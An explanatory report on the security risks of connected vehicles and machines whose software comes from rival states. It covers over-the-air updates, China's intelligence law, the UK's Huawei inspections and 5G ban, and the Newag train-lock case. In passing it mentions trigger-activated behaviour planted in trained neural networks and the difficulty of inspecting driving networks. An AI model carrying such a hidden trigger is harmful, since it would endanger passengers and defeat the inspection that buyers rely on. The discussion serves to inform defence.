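# Trusting Vehicles, Drones and Robots Whose Software Comes from a Geopolitical Rival

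## What a foreign supplier can do to a machine it has sold

Many new cars, buses, drones and robots exchange data with their maker's computers throughout their use, and the maker can replace their software remotely. The supplier (the company that made the machine, or a component or program in it) usually keeps some access after the sale. This is convenient for most owners because repairs and new features arrive without a visit to a workshop. It became a security concern when large numbers of these machines began to come from countries that the buyer's government regards as strategic opponents. The United States has restricted Chinese and Russian vehicle software for this reason, and China has restricted where Tesla's cars may go.

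### From the camera to the maker's servers

When a car brakes automatically for a pedestrian, its cameras, radar and, in some models, LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light, record the street many times a second. A driving computer combines these recordings, identifies the pedestrian, predicts where they will be a moment later and calculates a new speed. It sends the result over the car's internal network to the brake control unit, a separate small computer, which raises the brake pressure at the wheels. Another unit controls the steering in a similar way. In some newer designs, a single neural network replaces several of these steps and turns sensor data directly into driving commands.

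The car may keep a recording of the event, and its mobile-network module, in effect a built-in phone, can send it to the maker's servers. The maker's engineers use recordings from the whole fleet to train the next version of the driving software, which the car later receives through the same module. The car's design determines how far an incoming message can travel inside it. Many cars have a gateway, a computer that filters traffic between the module and the control units, but a maker that updates brake software by radio has to let its own updates through. In electric cars, the battery management system, which monitors and controls charging, also offers a digital way in for sabotage, according to *Connected Vehicle Cybersecurity* (Weber and Pericàs Riera, 2025), a memo from the German Council on Foreign Relations.

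How much of the driving the software does varies a good deal. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts it into six levels:

| Level | What the software does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
| 3 | Drives under stated conditions | Takes over on request |
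| 4 | Drives under stated conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, while those conditions hold |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving, and the software that does it is called an automated driving system. The level determines who is responsible for the driving, not what the software can physically do, since a level 2 car already has motors and valves that turn the wheels and apply the brakes on a digital command.

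The German carmakers' association, the VDA, wants any European security rule to exempt levels 1 to 2+ (the plus is an industry label for advanced assistance), arguing that they pose no grave risk. Weber and Pericàs Riera, who report the VDA's position, count advanced driver assistance among the parts particularly exposed to sabotage and espionage. The VDA's argument is reasonable for a mild steering error, which an attentive driver can correct but an empty robotaxi cannot. It is much weaker for sudden hard braking on a motorway, and it doesn't apply to the cameras, which can record the same streets at level 2 as at level 4.

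### Who makes the parts

A vehicle's brand identifies only one of its suppliers. *Mapping the Automated Mobility Ecosystem* (Mourtzouchou, Garus and colleagues, 2026), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides the technology of automated vehicles into 45 components in 12 categories and lists the companies that offer each one. A company counts once for each component it offers, so 937 companies yield 1,940 component–supplier pairs. US firms account for 369 of these pairs, Chinese firms for 352, EU firms for 343, Japanese firms for 300 and South Korean firms for 264.

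The EU's share is 17.7%, almost level with China's. It is about 12% in decision and planning software, which computes commands such as braking, and nearly 23% in the vehicle control and actuation parts that carry them out.

Mourtzouchou and colleagues also looked at 122 automated services, including robotaxis, trucks, shuttles and delivery robots. The operator had developed the driving software itself in 64% of the 89 cases where the developer was publicly known. Hardware mostly came from outside firms, which supplied the onboard AI computer in 87% of 23 cases and the LiDAR in 77% of 13. A city that hires a robotaxi service may therefore depend on the operator for the software and on several other companies for the hardware.

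The mapping counts offers rather than sales, so a firm with one little-used product weighs as much as a firm whose part is in millions of cars. The data are preliminary and come largely from public documents. A government cannot use them to find out how many vehicles on its roads run a rival's software, which is the number it would most like to have for judging the security risk.

### Updates and signatures

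An over-the-air update is new software that a machine receives by radio. The supplier's engineers compile the software and place it on a server. A car contacts the server at intervals, downloads the software and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, the control unit typically writes the new version into spare memory, restarts and runs it.

The supplier signs each update with a private key, which is a secret number, and builds a matching public key into every car. To sign an update, the engineers compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if anyone alters a single character, and use the private key to produce a signature for that hash. The car computes the hash of the file it receives and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. An outsider without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, and any change to a signed file makes the check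 fail.

The signature proves who sent the update and that nobody changed it on the way, but not what the program does. An update that disables the brakes on a certain date passes the same check as one that fixes the radio, if the supplier signed both.

An inspection that finds nothing wrong covers only the software version tested, and a new version may arrive the following week. The supplier can also send different software to different vehicles, because its servers can identify individual cars, so a car tested in a laboratory may not run the same software as one parked outside a ministry.

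### Hidden behaviour, data exfiltration and harmful updates

A buyer faces three separate risks. First, the machine may be sold with hidden behaviour that a trigger, such as a date, a place or a radio command, switches on. This may be a hidden function, which a programmer deliberately wrote into ordinary code without telling the buyer, or behaviour planted in a trained neural network. Second, the machine may send recordings, positions or phone contacts to someone the owner did not intend to receive them, which is called data exfiltration. Third, a remote update may change or stop a machine that contained nothing suspicious when it was delivered. An inspector who reads every line of the delivered code can check that version for hidden functions, but cannot check updates that have not yet been sent.

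A hidden function is put there deliberately, while a vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider in, whether or not anyone intended it. Intent is hard to determine from a program's code. A password that a programmer added for testing and forgot to remove gives the same access as one left in on purpose. The case for a hidden function is stronger when the code has no plausible use in normal operation, when someone disguised it, or when internal documents explain it.

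Debate about foreign machines often confuses three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether a maker could stop its buses from abroad, which engineers can test. The second is whether the maker or its government would do so, for which the evidence is laws, doctrine and past conduct. The third is whether anyone has done so, for which the evidence is logs, intercepted traffic or a bus that stopped. Any maker that offers remote updates, including makers in allied countries, has some capability of this kind, so finding it does not show that the maker intends to use it or has used it.

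Williams (2020), in *Beyond Huawei and TikTok*, distinguishes for US policy between risks inherent in new technologies and risks that come from China's governing system. A poorly secured update server in Detroit or Stuttgart is a technology risk, and anyone who breaks into it gains the maker's access to the machines it has sold. Only the governing-system risk depends on the supplier's nationality, and it is the one that a ban by country addresses most directly.

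### Why a supplier differs from a hacker

An outside attacker has to find a vulnerability, work from the mobile-network module towards the control units, and start again when the maker repairs the flaw. The supplier can skip these steps because it wrote the software, runs the servers and holds the signing key, and it can reach the whole fleet in one update campaign. A co-author of the German memo calls this "privileged access". The supplier's traffic also doesn't stand out, because cars contact their maker every day, and the encryption that protects it from eavesdroppers usually prevents the owner from reading it too.

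In other ways the supplier is worse placed than a hacker. It is publicly known and has staff, property and contracts in the buyer's country. A harmful update also carries its digital signature, so anyone who keeps a copy can trace it to the holder of the signing key.

A state can also collect data without a supplier. Williams's list of breaches involving Chinese hackers includes the theft of records on 22 million Americans from the US government's personnel office and on 147 million from the credit-reporting company Equifax. Both were break-ins from outside, so a ban on foreign suppliers would not have stopped them.

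### China's National Intelligence Law

If a rival state can give a supplier orders, it can use the supplier's access. The US Commerce Department argues on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Connected Vehicles* page that China and Russia require companies to cooperate with their security services, and could therefore force a carmaker or parts supplier to hand over data or even allow remote access to US vehicles. In China's case, critics mainly cite a law that the legislature adopted on 27 June 2017 and amended in 2018.

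Article 7 of the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) obliges organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 10 lets the agencies use necessary methods at home and abroad, and Article 14 lets them require the help that Article 7 describes, though no article mentions backdoors or software updates. Their staff may examine files (Article 16) and requisition communications equipment and buildings (Article 17). Anyone who obstructs them risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the act is a crime (Article 28). The agencies must act lawfully, respect human rights and protect the legitimate interests of individuals and organisations (Article 8). They may not abuse their powers (Article 19), and anyone may report them if they do (Article 27).

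Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, read the law broadly soon after it passed. The law doesn't define "intelligence work", give anyone an explicit right to refuse or provide a procedure for suspending an improper demand. It also leaves open whether simply failing to help counts as obstruction. The draft of May 2017 named "enterprises" among those who must assist, but the final text refers only to "organisations". Tanner sees this change as a softening of uncertain practical value. Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, a brief from the Swedish National China Centre, thinks the drafters chose the general word to cover every type of organisation. Carlsson's reading fits the ordinary meaning of the word better, and Chinese officials have not argued that companies are exempt.

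*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Geng Shuang's Regular Press Conference on February 18, 2019* records China's response to US criticism. The spokesperson said that critics ignored the limits on Chinese intelligence agencies and that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and others had similar laws. He added that China "has not asked and will not ask" companies to install backdoors or break local laws to collect data stored in other countries. Global Times (2025), in *China never requires firms, individuals to legally supply data gathered abroad*, reported that the ministry repeated much the same assurance in January 2025. The assurance covers only data stored abroad, not recordings that a car has already sent to a server in China.

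*Is Huawei compelled by Chinese law to help with espionage?* (Yang, 2019) compares a legal opinion commissioned by Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, with the views of other lawyers. The opinion, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, argued that no Chinese law empowers the authorities to demand backdoors, that the law protects a company's legitimate interests, and that it does not apply to Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. Lester Ross, a partner at the US firm WilmerHale in Beijing, called the argument about backdoors "disingenuous" because the general duty to cooperate would still apply. Another Beijing lawyer, Wang Congwei, said that Huawei could not refuse. Carlsson finds nothing in the law to stop it from covering a whole Chinese corporate group, so a parent company could instruct its foreign branches to cooperate.

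Legal scholars also disagree. In *The Zhong Lun Declaration* (2019), Donald Clarke examines the opinion at length and finds it unconvincing. Clarke reports that Jacques deLisle of the University of Pennsylvania submitted a statement that largely supports Huawei's position.

No court has settled the matter. Yang found no public example of a company that had refused such a request and stayed in China, and one Chinese lawyer said the country has no "litigation path" for a refusal. By contrast, Microsoft won an appeal against a US demand for data stored in Dublin. That difference is now somewhat smaller, because the United States then passed a law that compels companies to hand over data they store overseas.

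Some critics think the wording of Article 7 hardly matters. *Lawfare by proxy*, an essay from Sinopsis, a China research project that follows Huawei in Central Europe, argues that the Communist Party stands above the legal system and that refusal was hardly possible before 2017 either. On this view, Western governments cite the law because it is easier to point to than the workings of a one-party state. This is probably the stronger form of the argument, but it implies that a narrower law would reassure nobody and that the text of Article 7 adds little to what was already known about the risk. Whether the argument rests on the law or on the Party's power, it concerns what Beijing could require of a carmaker and is not evidence that Beijing has required it.

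### What abuse would cost the supplier

A supplier also has its own reasons to resist such orders. A carmaker that stopped a foreign fleet on its government's orders could expect to lose that export market and probably several others, and to face lawsuits wherever it had assets. Article 25 of the intelligence law provides compensation for property losses connected with helping the agencies, but it is unlikely to cover losses on that scale. Suspicion alone already costs suppliers money. Carlsson warns that awareness of the law may damage trust in Chinese companies worldwide. *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the law led the targets of Chinese espionage to scrutinise Chinese companies and citizens.

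These reasons restrain some acts more than others. A supplier has more reason to fear discovery if it stops a fleet, which people would notice within minutes, than if it secretly copies location records, which may never come to light. The restraint also weakens when the supplier has less to lose. A company already shut out of a market gives up little there by misusing its machines that are still in use. The commercial argument would count for least in an armed conflict, when trade between the two countries might have stopped anyway.

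## Huawei and 5G: inspection first, then a ban

From 2010, Britain let Huawei supply national phone and broadband networks on condition that security-cleared engineers in England could examine its equipment and read its source code. Britain did not rely on the company's commercial interests to keep the networks safe. In January 2020 it restricted Huawei's role in 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and in July it banned the company from 5G. According to *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, Britain may have been able to scrutinise Huawei's technology more closely than any other supplier's. The inspectors' annual reports are therefore unusually good evidence of how much a buyer can learn about a foreign supplier's software when the supplier cooperates.

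### The centre in Banbury

Huawei became a major supplier to British telecoms companies after it won work on BT's network upgrade in 2004, and later sold to Vodafone, EE, O2, TalkTalk, Virgin Media and Sky. In 2010 the company and the government agreed on safeguards. The main one was the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened that November in Banbury, Oxfordshire. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015), Huawei owned the centre, employed its staff and paid all its costs. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, sponsored the staff's security clearances, which were at the level the intelligence services require of their own people. The managing director at the time had spent 40 years at GCHQ.

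A supplier that pays its own inspectors has a conflict of interest, and in 2013 a parliamentary committee asked for an urgent review. The government then created the Oversight Board in early 2014. A senior GCHQ official, who later headed its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chaired the board. A Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from ministries, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ decided when members disagreed. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters had interfered with the centre's budget, hiring or programme, and found no major concerns. They did not judge the technical work, which GCHQ and later the NCSC reviewed. The board agreed its reports unanimously, so Huawei's representatives accepted the criticisms in them.

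The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and 39 at the end of both 2019 and 2020. It aimed to examine every relevant product at least once every two years. In 2019 it completed 42 examinations of single products and four of equipment combined as it was in an operator's network. When the inspectors found a flaw, they normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. They could delay giving Huawei the full details if the flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, and did so in 2019.

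### What the inspectors found

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) records several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues that inspectors found the previous year. Many were basic mistakes with serious effects, such as default passwords, weak cryptography and programs that an outsider could crash with a malformed message. Some remained from earlier versions of the software, even though the centre had already reported them.

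The software of a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network by radio, shows how the problems arose. It used OpenSSL, a common encryption library that engineers need to keep up to date because it handles data from untrusted sources. One version of the software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL from four different releases, and 304 partial copies. A later version had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

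The inspectors also counted calls to functions that copy data in memory. The unsafe versions do not check whether the data fits, so an attacker can sometimes overwrite neighbouring memory and take control. Huawei's own rules prohibited many of the unsafe functions, yet on a circuit board that faced the public network, about 11% of the direct calls to one family of copying functions were unsafe. In some source files, programmers had redefined the name of a safe function so that it called the unsafe one. An auditor who searched for the safe name would have believed the problem was fixed. The oversight board wrote that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". A wish to get past Huawei's internal coding rules explains this disguise well enough, although disguise can also be a sign of a hidden function.

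Many of Huawei's circuit boards also ran an old operating system from another company. All programs on it shared one memory space, so a flaw in any of them could expose everything else. Its maker was due to end mainstream support in 2020, well before Huawei planned to retire the products. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and dealt with another 35% in 2020. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which left a quarter still to fix.

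In 2019 the centre found critical flaws in Huawei's fixed broadband equipment, and British operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect their networks. Huawei repaired the flaws on time, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) describes how the repair also added a command that switched off other security checks. Huawei had by then promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering, but the NCSC saw no credible plan for the money. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) credits Huawei with fixing every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but still finds no overall improvement in the quality of its products.

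These results do not show that Huawei's equipment was worse than Ericsson's or Nokia's. Britain had no similar centre for either company, and forty specialists with access to the source code would probably find embarrassing faults in most large telecoms products. The stronger criticism is that the same kinds of fault kept returning for years after the inspectors pointed them out.

### Whether the inspected code was the installed code

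For years the inspectors could not show that the source code they read in Banbury was the code that British networks ran. Programmers write and read source code, but equipment executes machine instructions called a binary, which is made from source code in a process called a build. Huawei built the binaries in China, and the operators installed them. A build uses compilers, ready-made libraries and many settings, and a change in any of them can change the binary.

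To check that Huawei's source code matched the binary it had released, the centre had to build the code with the same tools and settings and compare the result with that binary. The two files did not have to be identical, but the inspectors had to explain every difference. An unexplained difference might be harmless or might be code the inspectors had never seen. The board called a successful match "binary equivalence".

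The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed because it did not have all the code. The HCSEC Oversight Board later explained that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only the parts for features that British operators had bought. Huawei promised the complete code in December 2016 and delivered it during 2017, and the inspectors noticed that every new package was larger than the old one. They had been examining incomplete code for about six years.

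Having the complete code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably repeat its own builds. Its build computers contained leftovers from earlier work. Some compilers were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some could produce different binaries from the same source. Components with the same version number had different contents. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes a four-product trial that had produced one repeatable build after much effort on all sides. A year later, no British operator had been able to install that build, because it depended on other software versions that their networks did not have.

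By the end of 2019 the centre had verified eight builds, and it reported the same number for 2020. Huawei promised binary equivalence for all official releases, from December 2020, of the network products it sold in Britain. The NCSC doubted this would last, because Huawei was producing the matches as a special project for Britain without changing its normal way of working. If a supplier adopts reproducible builds, a general remedy for this problem, the comparison becomes routine.

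A match proves that the inspectors read the right code, but not that the code is safe or that they understood it. It also applies to only one version. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and Huawei's patches changed large parts of the product. The centre had to analyse a separate body of code for each operator.

### What "limited assurance" meant

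The board advised the government's National Security Adviser on whether the safeguards worked. Until 2017 it said they had sufficiently mitigated any risks from Huawei's equipment, according to a government summary of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017). In July 2018 it said it could offer "only limited assurance", mainly because the link between source code and binaries was missing and the old third-party software was about to lose support.

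The phrase described how much the board could vouch for, and did not mean that anyone had broken into the networks. In 2020 the board said that its verdict did not imply that British networks had become more vulnerable than a year earlier. Even the limited assurance depended on the centre. Because of its work, the NCSC understood the faults in the installed equipment fairly well and could tell Huawei how to repair them in an emergency. The board warned that new products would be harder to manage, since nobody in Britain had yet learned their weaknesses.

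The change in 2018 also shows that the earlier assurances had weaker support than the public might have thought. The board reported in its first three years that the risks were under control, although the inspectors had known since 2011 that they could not match source code to binaries. An inspection can run for years, with competent staff and clean audits, before anyone establishes that the source code being inspected matches the software in use.

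### No finding of Chinese interference

The inspectors did not report a hidden function. In 2019 and 2020 the board recorded the NCSC's view that the defects it had identified were not the result of Chinese state interference. The NCSC attributed them to poor engineering, which many different attackers could exploit. As far as the NCSC knew, nobody had used the 2019 set of vulnerabilities in Britain.

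In an April statement, Huawei (2019) said that the board's latest report confirmed that "backdoors" in its technology did not exist. The report contains no such finding. It gives an opinion on what caused the faults the inspectors found, and says they could not be sure that the code they had read was the code that was running. The equipment could therefore have had no hidden functions, or it could have had one that the inspectors had no chance to see.

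The risk would have remained even if Huawei's equipment had no hidden function. According to the NCSC, an attacker who knew of these vulnerabilities and had sufficient access might read users' traffic or disable part of a network. Huawei's staff were well placed to know where the weaknesses were, because the company received the centre's reports and knew its own products. A state that wanted to misuse that knowledge could leave a careless mistake unrepaired instead of planting a flaw. This possibility follows from Huawei's position, but the reports contain no evidence that it happened.

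### Restriction in January 2020, ban in July

On 28 January 2020 the British government decided to keep Huawei in 5G, with limits. In its advice to operators, the NCSC (2020) said that it identifies a "high risk vendor" by considering the quality of the company's engineering, its past behaviour, its home state's influence over it, and that state's ability to carry out cyber attacks on Britain. It classed Huawei as high risk because the company had a large share of the British market, its engineering was poor and opaque, it was under US sanctions, and China's 2017 intelligence law could oblige it to act against British interests. The NCSC also judged that the Chinese state had carried out cyber attacks on Britain and would continue to do so.

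The advice kept high-risk suppliers out of the network core, the central systems that identify users, route their traffic and manage the rest of the network. In the access network, which includes the base stations, a high-risk supplier could provide at most 35% of the sites and carry at most 35% of the traffic. It could not supply equipment near certain places important to national security. Operators had three years to meet these limits. The cap limited their exposure to Huawei without leaving them dependent on very few suppliers, as excluding it entirely would have done.

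This plan lasted less than six months. The United States had restricted Huawei's access to American technology in May 2019, but the company had stockpiled parts and replaced many American chips with its own designs. On 15 May 2020 the US government extended its restrictions to the chips Huawei designed. The new rule required a factory anywhere in the world to get a US licence before supplying Huawei with these chips if it made them with controlled American technology, which practically every advanced chip factory used.

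In its analysis of the sanction, the NCSC identified two problems. The evaluation centre was legally part of Huawei's British company, so the rule could stop it from receiving the equipment and binaries it had to examine. The NCSC and Huawei fixed this by moving the centre into a separate company in November 2020. The larger problem was that Huawei would have to redesign its products. It could use other firms' general-purpose chips in equipment not designed for them, but its record gave the NCSC little confidence that it would do this safely. Or it could develop new chip-making tools without American technology, which would normally take decades. The centre, which already found it hard to recruit staff, would then have had to examine unfamiliar tools as well as unfamiliar products.

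On 14 July 2020 the digital secretary, Oliver Dowden, told Parliament that operators could not buy Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and must remove what they had by the end of 2027. The government expected the change to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by up to three years (Johnston, 2020, *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*). BT and Vodafone had warned that they would need at least five years to remove the equipment (ITPro, *UK gov bans Huawei from 5G network in major U-turn*).

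Not everyone accepted the technical explanation as the whole story. *The U.K. is finally banning Huawei's 5G equipment* (Meyer, 2020) described the decision as giving in to pressure from Washington and many Conservative members of Parliament. *The NCSC advice over Huawei is convoluted but ultimately makes sense*, published on the trade site Telecoms.com, found the reasoning plausible but said it made the January policy look flimsy.

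Both explanations are probably partly true. The NCSC's argument justifies a halt to purchases, because the inspectors could no longer expect to understand new equipment. It less obviously justifies making operators remove equipment from before the sanction, which the NCSC's safeguards still covered in July. Politics may better explain the removal. The seven-year deadline also suggests that ministers did not consider the installed equipment an immediate danger.

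### Removal by 2027

The ban began as policy and advice. Parliament gave ministers the legal powers to enforce it in November 2021, and in October 2022 the government issued binding directions to 35 operators. They had to remove Huawei equipment from the network core by the end of 2023 and from 5G by the end of 2027. BT missed the first deadline, although it had moved nearly all its core traffic off Huawei equipment by then. As of December 2026, the operators have about a year left to finish removing it from 5G.

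The public has less information about this stage than about the inspections. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the board's annual report had not appeared since 2021, although the centre was still working in Banbury. The detailed public record therefore ends before most of the equipment was removed, and it does not show whether faults in the remaining equipment have decreased.

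### Australia, the EU and Germany

Australia, which had no inspection centre, had excluded Huawei in August 2018. Its government told operators that they might fail to protect their 5G networks if they used suppliers that a foreign government could direct outside the law. It named no company, but Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE understood that they were excluded. Australian officials argued that 5G moves sensitive functions from the core towards the base stations, so keeping a supplier out of the core no longer keeps it away from those functions. Britain rejected that argument in January 2020 and relied on the boundary between the core and the access network. Six months later it banned Huawei too. *UK fully bans Huawei from 5G* (Bushell-Embling, 2020) presented the ban as following Australia, but the NCSC's reason was that effective inspection was no longer possible.

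The Australian approach is cheaper and quicker, and it does not depend on what anyone finds in the code. A supplier therefore cannot regain access by improving its engineering. Under the British approach, Huawei had a way to prove itself, and inspectors found several hundred faults each year for operators to repair. Those repairs made the networks safer whether or not China ever meant to attack them.

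The European Union left the decision to its members. Its non-binding 5G toolbox of January 2020 recommended that governments assess how risky each supplier is, keep high-risk suppliers out of key parts of the network and avoid depending on a single company. By the time of City AM's report, ten EU countries had restricted or banned Huawei. The European Commission now wants to make such restrictions compulsory through its 2026 revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act.

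Germany negotiated with its operators. In July 2024 the interior ministry announced contracts in which Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telefónica Germany agreed to remove Huawei and ZTE components from their 5G cores by the end of 2026. By the end of 2029 they must also replace Huawei's and ZTE's management software, which controls the access and transport networks, but they can keep much of the hardware, including antennas. The deal is easier on the operators than the British ban, and it concentrates on the software that could reconfigure many sites at once. Whether it is enough depends on how much a supplier can still control its base stations once another company's software manages them.

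### How far the comparison with vehicles goes

Updates would cause almost the same problem for vehicles. Inspectors who returned to each car model every two years, as the centre aimed to do with Huawei's products, would often be studying software that the cars no longer run. They would also face the source-to-binary problem, which would be harder to solve because the software in one car comes from several companies.

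British operators also depended on Huawei to repair faults, so Britain could not simply cut the company off. The NCSC worried that future US sanctions could end that help, and it recommended building a British capability to maintain the equipment. A government that blocks updates from a foreign carmaker would face the same trade-off. It would close one route for sabotage but leave known vulnerabilities open to other attackers.

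Removal would be harder with cars. The £2 billion cost in Britain fell on a few large companies that regularly replace their equipment anyway. Replacing a million cars worth £15,000 each, for example, would cost £15 billion, and the cars would belong to households. A government can stop new sales at much lower cost, but cars already on the road may stay in use for well over a decade.

Telecoms operators can protect themselves in ways that car owners cannot. They employ security staff, test new software before installing it and can block suspicious connections to their equipment. When the centre found the broadband flaws in 2019, it alerted the few companies concerned and they acted. A driver given the same warning could do little except stop using the car. Operators also run their own network core, from which they control the rest of the network. For a fleet of private cars, the nearest equivalent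 is the maker's update and data servers, which the supplier itself usually runs. The British rule of January 2020, which kept the supplier out of the core but allowed it at the edge, therefore has no simple counterpart for cars.

The harm also differs. A failed network can block emergency calls and disrupt a whole country, but users can encrypt much of what they send over it. Encryption cannot protect a passenger whose car brakes without warning. The NCSC noted that government networks could still run over public networks with a high-risk supplier's equipment, because they have their own security and do not depend on the public network for it.

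The last difference is that a neural network is harder to inspect than Huawei's code, which was messy but consisted of instructions that a programmer could follow line by line. The behaviour of a neural network that drives a car depends on millions or billions of numbers set in training. An inspector could confirm that the car contains exactly the file of numbers that the maker submitted, but could not tell from reading it what the car will do when it meets a particular sign or pattern on the road.

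## Hidden functions found in Polish trains and diesel cars

Britain's inspectors found careless code in Huawei's equipment but reported no hidden function. Researchers have documented hidden functions in two kinds of vehicle. Trains from the Polish manufacturer Newag contained software that stopped them after other companies had serviced them, and Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that reduced pollution during official tests. Volkswagen admitted using its software, but Newag denies installing the software that stopped its trains. Neither maker was working for a rival state, and the suspected motives were commercial, but the same methods could be used for sabotage. The cases show what a programmer can hide in a vehicle, how long it can stay hidden and how outsiders find it.

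### Trains that would not start

Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in south-west Poland, runs eleven of Newag's Impuls electric trains, which need a major service after a million kilometres. An independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract to service them with a bid of about $5.5 million, roughly $750,000 less than Newag's, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023).

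SPS took the first train apart, had the components checked and reassembled everything following about 20,000 pages of instructions. In spring 2022 the onboard computer showed that the train was ready, but the inverters supplied no voltage to the motors. The second train failed in the same way, and so did another Impuls at a workshop in Szczecin. The operator lost its six longest trains and had to cut its timetable. Newag said a "safety system" had blocked the trains, but the instructions contained no reference to one.

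The delays cost SPS 2 million złoty (about €462,000) in contract penalties, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish manufacturer accused of programming failures into its trains* (2023). The operator concluded, as any outside observer would have, that SPS lacked the necessary knowledge. It sent trains back to Newag, which got them working again for an additional fee.

### How Dragon Sector read the software

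SPS hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group known for winning hacking competitions. They had no source code, so they had to reverse engineer the software, working out what it did from the machine instructions installed on the train's computer. The computer maker's tools could load software onto the computer but could not copy it off. The researchers eventually found a debugging connection and downloaded the memory byte by byte. They then had to improve Ghidra, a program that translates machine instructions into a more readable form, because it handled this type of processor poorly.

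The researchers found their first useful clue by comparing trains that ran with trains that should have run but didn't. Almost every train had a different software version, but certain stored values were nonzero in some trains and zero in others. The researchers could test their guesses at a desk, because the computer worked for a short time outside the train. They got the first train moving at 8:42 one morning, less than an hour before a visit by the operator, which had been about to cancel SPS's contract.

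Explaining why the trains had stopped took months more. The researchers found several conditions, in different combinations on different trains:

| What the software checked | When it stopped the train |
|---|---|
| Position | After at least ten days at one of several listed workshops |
| Idle time | After more than 21 days without moving |
| Components | After a part with a different serial number replaced the original |
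| Distance | After a million kilometres |
| Date | From 21 November, with a false report of a compressor failure |

The software defined each workshop as a rectangle of latitudes and longitudes. One rectangle covered the Bydgoszcz site of PESA, a competing train maker. Another covered one of Newag's own workshops, but the code attached an extra condition to it, presumably so that someone could test the lock there.

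The date lock contained a mistake. Its programmer seems to have wanted the train to fail during a service planned for November 2021, but the code tested the day, month and year separately, requiring a day of at least 21, a month of at least 11 and a year of at least 2021. All three conditions hold only from the 21st onward in November and December, and the train was out of service on those days in 2021. It returned in January 2022 and ran normally until 21 November, when it stopped although nobody was servicing it. In *Newag admits*, Woźniak describes the resulting pattern in train 31WE-015, which locks on 21 November, recovers on 1 December, locks again on 21 December and recovers on 1 January.

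On some trains, an undocumented sequence of button presses in the cab and on the computer's screen could also undo the lock. A software update removed this option after the press reported that SPS had restarted a train. In one train, the researchers found a device connected to a mobile-network modem that received the lock's status from the onboard computer. Removing the device didn't stop anything else from working. It presumably allowed remote communication with the train, but BadCyber reports no evidence that anyone used it to stop a train.

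By the time Dragon Sector presented its findings at a conference on 5 December 2023, it had analysed the software of 29 trains from several operators. In 24 of them it had found functions that the official instructions did not describe.

### Newag's denial and the lawsuits

Newag denies the allegations in its 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is the Polish railway safe?"), saying it never introduced anything intended to make trains fail or to keep competitors from servicing them. It says that maintenance is only about 5% of its business, so breakdowns would damage its reputation for little gain. It blames SPS for taking on work without a software licence, and says the "hackers" may have caused faults in the control system.

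The argument about motive has some merit, but Newag had bid for this contract, and a small share of a train maker's business can still be a lot of money. SPS's missing licence could explain why its mechanics lacked a tool or a password, but not why the software contained the coordinates of other companies' workshops. Dragon Sector cannot have caused the first failures, because SPS hired the group after the trains had stopped.

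Newag has also suggested that competitors tampered with the software. This is harder to rule out, since the published evidence does not identify who wrote the locks. But a competitor would have had to install them on trains belonging to several operators, along with an exception for Newag's workshop. Woźniak adds that the screens in the driver's cab, which a separate system controls, displayed a copyright warning that seems to have depended on the same 21-day idle limit. Whoever wrote the locks apparently had access to both systems. The national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, considered Dragon Sector's conclusions trustworthy. Newag is the most plausible author, although most of the evidence comes from people its competitor paid.

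The company's white paper says that, before the public knew about the locks, the company reported suspected interference with a train's recorder to law enforcement in June 2022, and told the Internal Security Agency and military counter-intelligence in April 2023 that someone had interfered with the control system. It also says that Poland's competition office declined to open a case against the company in 2022. The antitrust and law enforcement authorities took up the matter after the publicity in December 2023, according to Rollingstock World's *Newaggate*. Radio Kraków's *Afera wokół firmy Newag nie cichnie* reported that the head of the rail regulator had no jurisdiction, because buyers and makers agree the terms of servicing in their contracts.

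Newag then sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024, *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*). It is seeking almost 6 million złoty for the alleged copyright infringement. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to exclude the public. Woźniak's account, from that stage of the trial, records no judgment. Even a ruling on copyright might not settle who wrote the locks.

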